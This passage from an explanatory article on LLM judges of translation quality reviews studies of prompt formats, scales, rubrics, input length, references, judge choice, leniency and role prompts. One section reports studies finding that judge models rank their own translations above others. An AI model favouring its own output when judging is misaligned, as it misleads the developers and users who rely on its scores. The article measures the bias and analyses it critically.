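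This mistake is also easy to make with translations. A good translation should get a "yes" to "Is this translation acceptable?" and a "no" to "Does this translation contain a serious error?" Similarly, a penalty total rises as a translation gets worse, while a score out of 100 falls. Answers need converting to a common direction before anyone compares them.

### Scales, labels and criteria

Coherence was the only one of the four tasks rated on a five-point scale, and the scale accounts for much of its instability. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the average loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074. Most changes on the full scale were by a single point.

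A yes-or-no scale can hide the effect of rewording a prompt, so steadier scores don't make it more trustworthy. If rewording lowers a judge's opinion of a translation from very good to barely acceptable, the score drops on a five-point scale but stays at "yes" on a two-point scale. Coarse scales also produce more ties.

*PrExMe! Large Scale Prompt Exploration of Open Source LLMs for Machine Translation* (Leiter and Eger, 2024) tested scales and labels directly on translations, and also on summaries. Leiter and Eger combined 24 ways of stating the task, 10 output formats and 3 overall prompt structures into 720 prompt templates. They ran these on seven open models, for more than 6.6 million prompts in all. The task statements included neutral, polite, sceptical and threatening versions. The formats included several numerical ranges and verbal labels such as "catastrophic", "indifferent" and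 "marvelous".

No format suited every model. Among the prompts whose scores agreed best with human ratings, Llama 3 70B used verbal labels 90% of the time and OpenOrca-Platypus2 13B only 8%. Changing the range from 0–100 to −100–100 barely affected which models did best as judges, but changing it to −1 to +1 could affect this strongly, and so could replacing simple labels with more elaborate ones. (These are rankings of the judges by their agreement with people, not of translation systems.)

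Leiter and Eger also tested whether choices that worked well in one prompt structure worked in another. The best output formats mostly stayed the best when the prompt told the model to reason step by step, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The same was not true of the best task statements. A developer with limited time would therefore do better to compare output formats than to refine the wording of the task statement.

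The seven models are now far out of date, and their particular preferences are mostly of historical interest. They often failed to give a usable score. In the first phase, the program found no score in 12.7% of answers and used an average instead. Comparing judges on several prompts is still worthwhile, because a single prompt may happen to suit one model and handicap another.

More detailed criteria helped less than one might expect in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025). The simplest prompt was an instruction to rate quality from 1 to 5. Another added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the most detailed prompt defined the criterion and described what each score meant. The table shows the correlation (Pearson's *r*) between judge and human ratings, averaged over eight datasets of summaries, stories, conversations and reasoning problems.

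| Judge | Quality only | Named criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

Naming the criterion helped GPT-4 Turbo, but adding the rubric made almost no difference. The smallest model in the table gained from both, while Phi-3 Medium did worse with the rubric than without it. The rubric helped most on two collections of short stories, where some criteria, such as surprise, were less familiar. On one collection, the average correlation rose from 0.273 to 0.340.

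These judges are also old, and the datasets contain no translations, but the pattern makes sense. A capable model has already learned roughly what "fluent" means, so a paragraph defining it adds little. A rubric is more likely to help when it includes something the model couldn't infer, such as a client's rule about formal address. Even then, the model may not follow it, as happened with the Egyptian Arabic translations in Apple's test.

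### How much text the judge sees

A judge should find the same errors whether it reads a document all at once or one passage at a time. Domhan and Zhu tested this on WMT's 2024 data by presenting the same translations as short segments, as whole documents and as groups of five documents. Source and translation together averaged about 100, 500 and 2,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process), respectively.

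The judges marked far fewer errors in the longer inputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers averaged about 300 tokens when it judged a whole document at once, but totalled about 1,000 when it judged the document's segments separately. Domhan and Zhu suggest that models are rarely trained on very long answers. In a large collection of ordinary chats, 99% of the replies were shorter than 516 tokens, which is too short to list every error in a long document.

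A text with fewer marked errors scores better, so a long chapter could outscore a short one simply because the judge stopped listing errors sooner. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also ranked the systems less accurately as the input grew. Asking the judge for one overall score did not solve the problem, and neither did replacing the usual short examples with five about as long as the text being judged.

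Domhan and Zhu's remedy is *focus sentence prompting*. The judge sees the full source and translation but marks errors in only one sentence, and the process repeats for every sentence. The judge can still catch a pronoun that refers to the wrong person two sentences back, but each answer stays short. The next table gives the share of system pairs ranked correctly when every prompt includes three worked examples.

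| Judge and input | Whole text at once | One sentence at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, one document | 72.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, five documents | 72.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, one document | 82.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, five documents | 72.6% | 86.6% |

These gains are larger than most of the differences between prompts in the Netflix study, but achieving them takes more computing time. For the five-document inputs, the full test took 58 minutes instead of 13 with Qwen2.5, and 156 minutes instead of 46 with DeepSeek-V3. The method also doesn't penalize the omission of an entire sentence, because there is no translated sentence to focus on. A separate check that every part of the source has a counterpart in the translation would help.

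An alternative is to fine-tune the judge model. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on human error marks for texts of all three lengths, it marked a steadier number of errors and kept its accuracy at ranking systems. It marked fewer errors in segments and single documents than the other methods did, so marking more errors is not necessarily better.

### With or without a reference

A reference translation gives the judge something to compare with, which could help most when the right translation depends on knowledge. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models*, tested this on sentences from novels that mention culture-specific things. In one example, a poor translation of a Chinese sentence turns a pipa, a kind of lute, into a banjo. The judge, GPT-5-nano, rated translations from 1 to 7 on five aspects of quality. Two professional bilingual annotators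 rated 100 translations for each of 12 translation directions.

The judge agreed with the annotators slightly better on every aspect when it had a reference. Kendall's tau rose most for fidelity, from 0.41 to 0.46, and least for naturalness, from 0.45 to 0.47. Yuan and colleagues call references indispensable, which is a strong claim given gains of only 0.02 to 0.05.

Yuan and colleagues also compare the judge's results with the agreement between the two annotators, measured by a tau of 0.42 to 0.49. The judge seems to do about as well, but the comparison favours it because they tested it without the translations on which the annotators differed by more than two points, which are probably the hardest to rate.

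Merx and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a reference in their study of translations for a stated audience and purpose. Adding one changed the judge's agreement with people by less than 0.07, measured by either Pearson's *r* or Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement rose in some cases and fell in others. The effects were less predictable than in the study of novels, but not necessarily smaller.

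The kind of text may explain the difference. A reference can give the judge the English name for a pipa. It is less useful for a sarcastic message to a friend, which has many good translations, and it could make the scores less accurate if the judge marks down a lively translation for differing from a plain reference. Neither study tests this directly. A team with references for some of its texts could have the judge score those texts with and without the references, and see which scores are closer to its own reviewers' ratings.

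### When system rankings survive

Most of these effects may cancel out if the goal is only to find the best translation system. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They had 22 models translate 200 English texts through a chain of four languages and back into English, using eight chains, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian. The judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, then compared the final English text with the original and marked the errors.

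Their main measure is the percentage of texts that score at least 80 under an MQM-style scheme. They also tried the raw MQM scores and a direct score from 0 to 100. The scores and model rankings correlated almost perfectly across all three methods, so the choice of rubric seems to matter little for separating strong systems from weak ones.

But this was an easy case for stable rankings. The judge compared English with English, so it never had to assess a translation in Quechua or Amharic. The models were also very far apart, with average pass rates from 86.7% down to 5.2%, and almost any sensible rubric would put the first above the last. Three models in the middle scored 52.4%, 51.9% and 51.4%, and a change of rubric could reorder them without much effect on the correlation. With 22 models, if three separate pairs of neighbours swap places, the squared differences in rank add up to 6, and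 Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{22\,(22^2 - 1)} \approx 0.997.$$

Developers often need to compare systems of similar quality, such as this month's version of a system and last month's. A near-perfect correlation over a wide range of systems is very little help with that comparison. It would be more useful to have the judge score both versions using several reasonable prompts and see whether the same one scores higher each time.

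## How much does the choice of judge model matter?

Changing the judge model can affect accuracy more than changing the prompt, mainly when comparing a strong model with a small one. Strong models differ less in accuracy, and their ranking can depend on the prompt. Judges with almost the same accuracy can differ widely in strictness, and some models rate their own translations more highly than other judges do.

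### Separating the judge from the prompt

In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected 1.07 million scores to measure how much scores vary with the judge and how much with the prompt. The four judges were the open models Aya Expanse 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B. They rated translations, summaries, answers to questions and solutions to maths problems on a scale from 1 to 5. The texts came from 13 datasets and were in 27 languages. All the prompts for a task used the same criteria.

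Mehrabi and colleagues used nine prompting strategies. The simplest gave the judge only the instruction and the criteria. Five others added a good and a bad example, asked for a score on each criterion first, asked for step-by-step reasoning, combined three runs of step-by-step reasoning, or gave the judge a role. The last three dealt with language. One used English instructions and told the judge not to penalise a text for being in another language, one put the whole prompt in the language of the text, and one told the judge to translate the text into English first. For translations, they used only seven strategies, leaving out step-by-step reasoning and the combined runs.

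Their measure is eta squared, the share of all the variation in the scores that goes with one factor:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

$SS_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the overall average. For $SS_{\text{factor}}$, replace each score with the average for its judge (or its prompt) and do the same sum. There is also an *interaction*, which is the variation that appears because a prompt affects one judge differently from another. In this invented example, two judges rate the same translation with two prompts:

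| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Judge Y | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The detailed prompt lowers one judge's score by a point and raises the other's by the same amount, so its average effect is zero. The squared distances from the overall average of 3 add up to 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. Each judge's average is 0.5 away from 3, which contributes 4 × 0.25 = 1 to that total, so the judge has an eta squared of 0.5. The prompt has an eta squared of 0, and the interaction between judge and prompt has the remaining 0.5. The prompt changed both judges' scores, but the bottom row alone doesn't show this.

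Across all four tasks, the choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation, the prompting strategy 1.2% and their interaction 5.6%. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the choice of judge matters much more than the choice of prompt, since its share is about seven times as large. But the three shares add up to only 15.5%, so about 85% of the variation comes from something else, such as differences between the texts.

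One odd combination of judge and prompt may also account for part of the judge and interaction shares. With the simplest prompt, Gemma's scores for human-written answers to questions averaged 2.29, while the overall average for that task was above 4.5. With the other prompts, its scores fell within the range of the other judges. Gemma clearly worked badly with the simplest prompt, but this is weak evidence of how much judges differ in general.

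### The same analysis for translation alone

The result for translation looks very different. The last column leaves out SSA-MTE, a collection of machine translations for 11 African languages.

| Factor | All four tasks | Translation | Translation without SSA-MTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.087 | 0.006 | 0.048 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Interaction | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.114 |
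| Language | 0.043 | 0.325 | 0.030 |

In the full translation data, the choice of judge explains slightly less of the variation in scores than the prompt does, and language explains far more than either. SSA-MTE supplies 12,565 of the 16,958 translations and is the only translation dataset with real system output; the others contain only human references. All the European translations are therefore human references, while most of the African ones are machine output of varying quality. The large share for language thus combines real differences in quality with any difficulty the judges have in reading Yoruba or Amharic.

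Eta squared is a share of the total variation in scores, so it is lower for every other factor when the translations in a dataset vary more. Suppose each cell of the invented table holds two translations, one scoring a point above the cell's average and one a point below. Eta squared for the judge drops from 0.5 to 0.17, even though the judges differ exactly as before.

The actual eta squared values, 0.048 without SSA-MTE and 0.006 with it, can be roughly converted back into points. Multiplying the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of eta squared gives the typical distance between one judge's average and the overall average. In a related check, the standard deviation was about 0.7 for human-written texts and 1.2 for system output. With 0.7 for the first value and 1.2 for the second, the distance is about 0.15 points without SSA-MTE and 0.09 points with it. The judges' average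 scores for translations were therefore close together in both cases, although one eta squared value is eight times the other.

Scoring human references can also hide differences between judges, because the references are mostly good. Their average rating was above 4.5 out of 5. A lenient judge and a strict one may both give a nearly perfect translation a 5, even if they would score a poor one very differently. The prompt template also shows a reference next to the text being judged. If the program put the same human translation in both places, the judge was comparing a text with itself, which would push its score even closer to 5.

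When scores are close to the top of the scale, they can hide differences between judges. In a related check, Mehrabi and colleagues had three of the judges rate translations and summaries produced by real systems. The judges' averages ranged from 3.32 to 3.68, a spread more than three times as wide as on human-written texts, where they ranged from 4.31 to 4.42. Aya's average was in the middle of the three on human-written texts but the highest by a clear margin on system output.

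Better data would not let this analysis show which judge is more accurate, or even whether the judges agree about which translations are good. The judge's share of the variation, eta squared, measures only whether some judges give higher scores on average. It would be zero for two judges who had the same average score but ranked the translations in opposite orders.

The interaction between prompt and judge model is the most dependable result. It is larger than the prompt's own effect in all four tasks, and for translation it is also larger than the judge's own effect, with or without SSA-MTE. For example, writing the prompt in the target language raised Gemma's average score and lowered Aya's.

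Mehrabi and colleagues also ranked the strategies by the average score each produced and compared the rankings between judges. For translation, the average rank correlation was 0.46 in languages with plenty of data but 0.04 in languages with the least. Across all the tasks, the two Qwen models responded to the strategies in similar ways (*r* = 0.82), while Gemma's responses were almost unrelated to those of the other three. A developer may be able to move a prompt to a larger model from the same family without testing it again, but would need to test it again on a model from a different family. The four judges are old, and the team tested commercial models only briefly.

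### Accuracy under one prompt

The study by Jawade and Wolfe at Netflix shows more directly how much accuracy depends on the model. Besides their prompt experiments, they tested a range of models on the same 2022 translations using one prompt, which had fixed headings and put all the examples in a single message. The table gives a selection of the results. The first column of figures shows the share of pairs of translation systems that each model ranked in the right order, and the second shows how accurately it ranked translations of the same sentence.

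| Judge | Weights | Ranking systems | Ranking segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort | closed | 92.34% | 56.12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 89.42% | 57.06% |
| o4-mini, low effort | closed | 89.05% | 54.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | closed | 87.23% | 55.84% |
| o1, high effort | closed | 86.13% | 56.37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 84.67% | 54.37% |
| GPT-4o | closed | 84.31% | 54.23% |
| Qwen3 32B | open | 83.58% | 52.74% |
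| GPT-4o mini | closed | 82.48% | 53.42% |
| Qwen3 8B | open | 76.64% | 50.57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | open | 76.28% | 50.02% |

OpenAI's o3 was the best at ranking systems, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best single model at ranking segments, though only by half a point. Open models mostly did worse, except Gemma 3 27B, which was level with GPT-4o. Within a model family, larger models did better. Two learned metrics, COMET-22 (57.44%) and a version of MetricX (58.83%), beat every judge at ranking segments, but unlike the judges, they had a reference translation.

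Results differed more between models than between prompts. Out of about 274 pairs of systems, o3 got 44 more right than Gemma 3 4B. In Jawade and Wolfe's earlier comparison of six prompts, the gap between a model's best and worst prompts was 8 pairs for Gemma 3 27B, 10 for GPT-4o, and 23 or 24 for the two small models.

But few developers are choosing between o3 and a model small enough to run on a laptop. The gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8 pairs, and changing the prompt made at least as large a difference to Gemma 3 27B. For developers choosing among strong models, the prompt may therefore matter as much as the model.

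The prompt can also change which of two models performs better. Gemma 3 4B beat GPT-4o mini at ranking systems with the original GEMBA-MQM prompt but lost to it with the single-message one. A newer model from the same company can also score lower than its predecessor. With the original prompt, the 2023 model GPT-4 scored 89.79% and GPT-4o scored 86.13%, probably because Kocmi and Federmann had developed the prompt on GPT-4.

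Qwen3 failed in a different way. With the original prompt and its reasoning mode off, it marked far more errors than the other models. Neither several changes to the prompt nor the recommended sampling settings fixed this. Guttmann and colleagues had similar trouble with Qwen3 on Czech–German text. The extra errors would not affect a ranking if they lowered every translation's score by the same amount, but Qwen3's poor accuracy suggests that they were spread unevenly across the translations.

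Raising the reasoning effort setting from low to high made little difference; o1 gained three pairs, o3 gained two, and o4-mini lost three.

These results come from a test set that has been public since 2022, so some models may have seen it in training. The models are also well behind the best of late 2026. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) provides some evidence from the language services company RWS about newer models. Its three judges are all small models: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On 300 samples, the average of their scores correlated well with the average of three professional annotators' scores (*r* = 0.78).

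That is encouraging for cheap judges, but the task was easier than judging a translation directly because the judges only compared English with English, as in Skorobogat and colleagues' round-trip test. The correlation is also for the three judges combined, so it can't show which was best.

### Equally accurate but not equally strict

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter*, tested ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of their tasks involved translation. In two of the tasks, the judges rated short English sentences, 501 for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined the ten models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales to make 120 judges per task, and compared the scores with averages from 10 to 15 human raters.

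Most of these choices made little difference. After conversion to a 7-point scale, a judge's average score typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points. The next table shows how many points the judge's average moved when one choice changed and everything else stayed the same.

| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Prompt detail | 0.05 | 0.15 |
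| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the model the dominant source of variation. This is true for sentiment but not quite for toxicity, where the scale mattered more. The exception came from a scale running from −3 to 3, on which judges gave toxicity scores that were too high, perhaps because they took 0 to mean "neutral" instead of the middle of the range. Without that scale, the effect of changing scales fell to 0.07 points and the model had the largest effect.

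No model was best throughout. When models were ranked by agreement with the human raters, five came first in at least one of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale for sentiment, and six did for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others. Agreement was very high overall, so a small change in scores could move a model several places. A ranking of strong judges from a single prompt and scale therefore means very little.

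The differences were larger in the third task. Each judge saw a difficult exam question, the verified answer and an answer written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether Gemini's answer was correct. There were 600 questions and 60 judges, one for each combination of ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the reasoning effort barely changed it.

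Vaugrante and Hagendorff also measured *leniency*, the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. The counts below are calculated from their figures for leniency and total errors. Each model gave about 3,600 verdicts.

| Judge | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 97.2% | 208 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 96.7% | 86.8% | 105 | 16 |
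| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 78.9% | 105 | 28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 58.6% | 78 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 44.2% | 57 | 72 |

GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are almost equally accurate, but GLM-5.3 accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers. If translation judges differ in the same way, the choice of judge matters when it decides which translations are published without human review. A lenient judge would let more bad translations through, while a strict one would send more good translations to human reviewers unnecessarily. Which error is worse depends on how much harm a bad translation could do, which is greater for a dosage instruction than for a hotel review.

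Leniency also depends on the prompt, and the percentage can mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro's leniency fell from 82.6% with the shortest prompt to 28.9% with the longest, even though it accepted slightly more wrong answers with the longest prompt (22 instead of 19). The percentage fell because the model rejected 54 right answers instead of 4. It is better to publish both counts than the ratio.

The accuracy figures are less reliable than they appear because the judges were scored partly against their own verdicts. When at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed on a verdict, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated it as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 questions, including 429 on which the judges were unanimous and so scored 100% by definition. If nearly all the judges made the same mistake, it counted as the right answer, and any judge that avoided it was marked wrong.

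People settled the other 47 questions by hand. Accuracy on these averaged only 64.4% and ranged from 33.7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 81.4% for the open model gpt-oss 120b. Two judges that differed only in the model disagreed on 36.5% of them. These are the hardest cases, so they exaggerate the differences between models, which are hard to see on the other 553 questions.

Judge models can also differ in whether they prefer longer or shorter text. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, compared five models on general chat answers. Llama and two Gemini models favoured longer answers, Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A translation's length depends mostly on the source, but translators can choose whether to explain a foreign term in a few extra words. If these preferences carry over to translation, the choice of judge could determine which version is rated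 better.

### Judges that favour their own translations

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score text from its own model, or its own model family, more highly than the text deserves. It is a problem whenever a model judges a comparison in which it or a sibling is competing, and it is easy to confuse with two other things. In this invented example, two judges score a translation by model X and one by another model:

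| | X's translation | The other translation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 90 | 85 |
| Judge Y | 84 | 79 |

Earlier studies measured self-preference by the gap between a judge's scores for its own text and for other models' text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) objects that this gap may reflect a real difference in quality. If judge X scores its own translation 5 points higher than another, and judge Y also scores X's translation 5 points higher, X's translation may simply be better.

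Judge X also scores its own translation 6 points higher than judge Y does. But it scores the other translation 6 points higher too, so it is lenient and shows no self-preference. If judge Y had given the other translation 83, judge X's score for that translation would have been only 2 points higher. The 4-point difference between the two gaps would then be a sign of self-preference, provided judge Y is impartial.

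*MITRA-Swarm* (2026), which describes a system for translating classical texts, reports that a judge inside the system scored the system's output 1.9 to 6.8 MQM points higher than a separate judge did in all 12 test conditions. The paper calls this self-preference, but a judge that was lenient toward every translation would produce the same gap. Telling the two apart requires both judges to score other systems' translations as well.

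Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, designed a better test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated the same human-written passages, and each then scored all three translations from 1 to 6 without a reference. Xu and colleagues converted the scores into ranks, with 1 as the best, and calculated

$$\text{bias} = \text{a model's rank for itself} - \text{its average rank from the other two}.$$

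A negative number means the model ranks its own translations higher than the other judges rank them. Using ranks prevents a lenient judge from looking biased just because all its scores are high.

| Direction | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From languages with little data into English | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| From English into those languages | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

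All three models favoured their own translations into English from languages such as Bemba and Aymara, but there was no consistent pattern for translations out of English. One possible reason is that a model that misreads a Bemba sentence when translating may misread it the same way when judging, so its own mistake looks correct. This would happen less often with English sources, which all three models understand well. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges also recognise and favour their own style, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

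The bias was strong enough to change who won. In another version of the test, each model also wrote the passages to be translated. Averaged over four languages, all three judges then ranked themselves first:

| Model ranked | Gemini as judge | GPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

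At most one of these verdicts about which model translates best can be right. But the size of the bias is uncertain because each model's ranking of its own translation is compared with the other two models' rankings instead of human ratings. A judge that moves its own translation up the ranking also moves others down. If all three models do this, each ranks lower with the other two than it should, and its own bias looks larger than it is.

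For languages with plenty of data, the judges' preference for their own translations was much smaller. In Chinese–English, again with passages the judges had written, Gemini gave itself 6.000 and the other two models 5.998. Claude gave itself 5.63 and the other two 5.54 and 5.58. Claude scored every model's translations about 0.4 points lower than Gemini did, while its preference for itself was less than 0.1. However, when almost every translation scores close to 6, there is little room for any preference to appear.

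Burkert and colleagues also found very little self-preference in their newer judges. They compared each judge's score with the average of the other two for the same text. A judge favoured models from its own company by only 0.025 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and most of that came from the Google judge. In the few cases where a judge scored its own exact model, it favoured that model by 0.035 points. None of the judges had to understand the foreign language, and for nearly every sentence the prompt stated the meaning that the translation had to keep. If self-preference comes partly from a model misreading the source the same way when it translates and when it judges, this design removes most of the opportunity for that.

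## Does it help to give the judge a role or to instruct it in the target language?

Giving the judge a role may help a little, but most role prompts researchers have tested also contain extra facts or scoring rules, which could explain the improvement. Instructions in the target language have helped some judges and hurt others, even on the same translations.

If a translator replaces a pun in a novel that doesn't work in English with a different joke, a judge given the role of a professional translator might score the new joke on whether it serves the same purpose as the pun, while one given the role of a literary critic might score it only on whether it is funny. The role would then change the judge's standards, so it could also change which translation ranks first.

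A role might instead change only how severely the judge scores. A "strict reviewer" could find the same errors but deduct more for each, which would lower the scores but largely preserve the ranking of the translations. Or the role might only supply information. "You are an English–Swahili translator" identifies the languages, and "This is a translation from English into Swahili" might work just as well.

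People who give the judge a role usually hope to change the standards it applies. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) gives the model the role of a professional Chinese–English translator, which "should evoke traits associated with the persona". But its prompt also requires JSON output, an explanation of each error and use of the MQM scheme, so a better result wouldn't show that the role caused it.

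### A translator with qualifications

The same problem affects the best evidence in favour of roles, from Mehrabi and colleagues' study of four open judges. Their role prompt describes the judge as a professional translator and linguistic evaluator with long experience. It also names an error scheme, by saying the judge is "trained in MQM", and the languages, by saying the judge specialises in, for example, English–Swahili. The plain prompt assigns a role too, since it begins "You are an evaluator of machine translation quality", so the study compares a short job title with a longer one that includes qualifications.

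The table shows Spearman's rho between the judges' scores and human scores. The four middle columns cover machine translations in 11 African languages. The last column is an average over three datasets: these translations, a set of English summaries and a small set of WMT translations.

| Prompt | Aya | Gemma | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B | Three-dataset mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.404 | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.483 |
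| English instructions, with a reminder not to penalise other languages | 0.326 | 0.406 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.422 |
| Instructions in the target language | 0.219 | 0.455 | 0.414 | 0.356 | 0.366 |
| Translate into English first | 0.244 | 0.331 | 0.266 | 0.250 | 0.321 |

The role prompt has the highest mean, 0.483, and Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that it offers the best overall trade-off. But all four figures for African languages are lower than that mean, so the other two datasets must have raised it, and one of those contains no translations.

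The table also leaves out the plain prompt, so it doesn't show how much the role added. The closest substitute is the second row, which uses the plain prompt plus the reminder. Compared with that row, the role prompt's correlation was higher by 0.078 for Aya, 0.031 for the larger Qwen model and 0.017 for each of the other two. Aya's gain is worth having, but the others are small, and any of them could come from the mention of MQM.

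The role prompt also seems to have changed how severely the judges scored different languages. On human reference translations, judges given the plain prompt scored English texts an average of 0.06 points higher (out of 5) than texts in the languages with the least data. With the role prompt, they scored English texts 0.38 points lower. The difference alone doesn't show whether the judges became harsher on English or more generous to languages such as Yoruba. The texts were the same under both prompts, so a developer who compares quality across languages could mistake the prompt's effect for a difference in quality.

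### Personas that change the rules

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) provides a more controlled test, although it doesn't involve translation. Small open models were given the correct answer to a question and judged whether a student model's solution was right. Laddha and colleagues ran five of these judges without a persona and with each of six personas, keeping the other settings the same. Each configuration produced 64,824 verdicts. The table shows the judges' accuracy for four of the personas when they had to answer in one word.

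| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient | Industry | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.79% | 86.67% | 76.59% | 86.29% | 87.08% |
| Qwen3 4B | 87.56% | 89.02% | 89.71% | 88.35% | 89.74% |
| Qwen3 14B | 89.51% | 89.38% | 89.40% | 89.33% | 89.36% |
| Phi-4 | 89.55% | 89.80% | 89.33% | 89.60% | 89.88% |
| Phi-4-mini | 88.22% | 86.86% | 86.93% | 86.82% | 87.51% |

The scores of the two strongest judges, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, hardly changed. Llama's score fell 10 points with the lenient persona, possibly because it followed the prompt's instruction to give partial credit and forgive errors, which is a bad rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. Phi-4-mini's score fell almost 12 points, from 87.61% to 75.70%, with the strict persona when it could reason at length.

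All six personas made Qwen3 4B's one-word verdicts more accurate, even though the strict and lenient ones should have opposite effects. All six made Phi-4-mini less accurate. Because opposite personas affected each judge in the same way, the change may come from adding any text at the start of the prompt, whatever identity it describes.

These judges were given the correct answer. A role could matter more for translation, where the judge has to decide what counts as good.

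Studies of other tasks give little reason to expect that a role will make a judge much more accurate. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found only small overall differences in quality. With a role, answers sounded more expert and were better structured, but they were less readable and direct. An expert role might likewise make a judge's explanations more convincing without improving its scores. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) reports that personas made all eight of the tested models worse at following instructions, which would be a problem for a judge that has to follow a rubric.

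*The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a prompt that gave the model a role with one that gave it background information for translating four newspaper editorials from Spanish into Chinese. Human MQM scores did not differ significantly between the two, but with only 12 translations per prompt, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

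### Judging as the poet

*Poller* (Wang, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a study of poetry, uses the most elaborate role. Five Chinese poets supplied 40 unpublished poems, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote an interpretation of each. The poets then scored the interpretations of their own poems from 0 to 100 on eight aspects, such as imagery, rhythm and emotion, and four LLM judges did the same. The judges were therefore rating explanations of Chinese poems rather than translations.

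With the plain prompt, every judge's average score was higher than the poets' average of 79.1. Wang and colleagues then told each judge to play the poem's author and gave it the poet's background and views on poetry, along with critics' comments on the poet's published work. Some versions of the prompt also required the judge to state its role before scoring, or told it that it had written the poem. The table shows the average scores.

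| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 90.1 |
| Poet persona | 89.6 | 88.6 | 92.7 | 91.0 |
| Persona, states its role first | 84.9 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Persona, "you wrote this poem" | 93.2 | 88.2 | 88.1 | 88.1 |
| Persona, "you wrote this poem", states its role first | 87.8 | 89.9 | 86.6 | 88.3 |

The persona alone brought GPT-4 and DeepSeek closer to the poets but moved Qwen and Claude further away. All four came closest when they began by stating their role, which cut GPT-4's gap from 14.4 points to 5.8. Wang and colleagues conclude that stating the role strengthens the model's identity as the poet.

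The basic persona prompt printed in the paper lists a ninth thing to score, "the most poetic sentence", which is missing from the prompt that did best. The second and third rows therefore differ in more than whether the role is stated, and the extra item may contribute to the gap between them. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison, because both prompts contain the extra item and differ only in whether the judge states its role. Stating it lowered GPT-4's average by 5.4 points and Qwen's by 1.4 but raised DeepSeek's by 1.7 and Claude's by 0.3, so the effect wasn't consistent across judges.

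Wang and colleagues' measure of error is also a problem, because it is only the gap between the judge's and the poets' average scores on each aspect. A judge could have an error of zero and still rank the interpretations backwards. The lower scores may mean the judges understood the poems better, or only that they became less generous.

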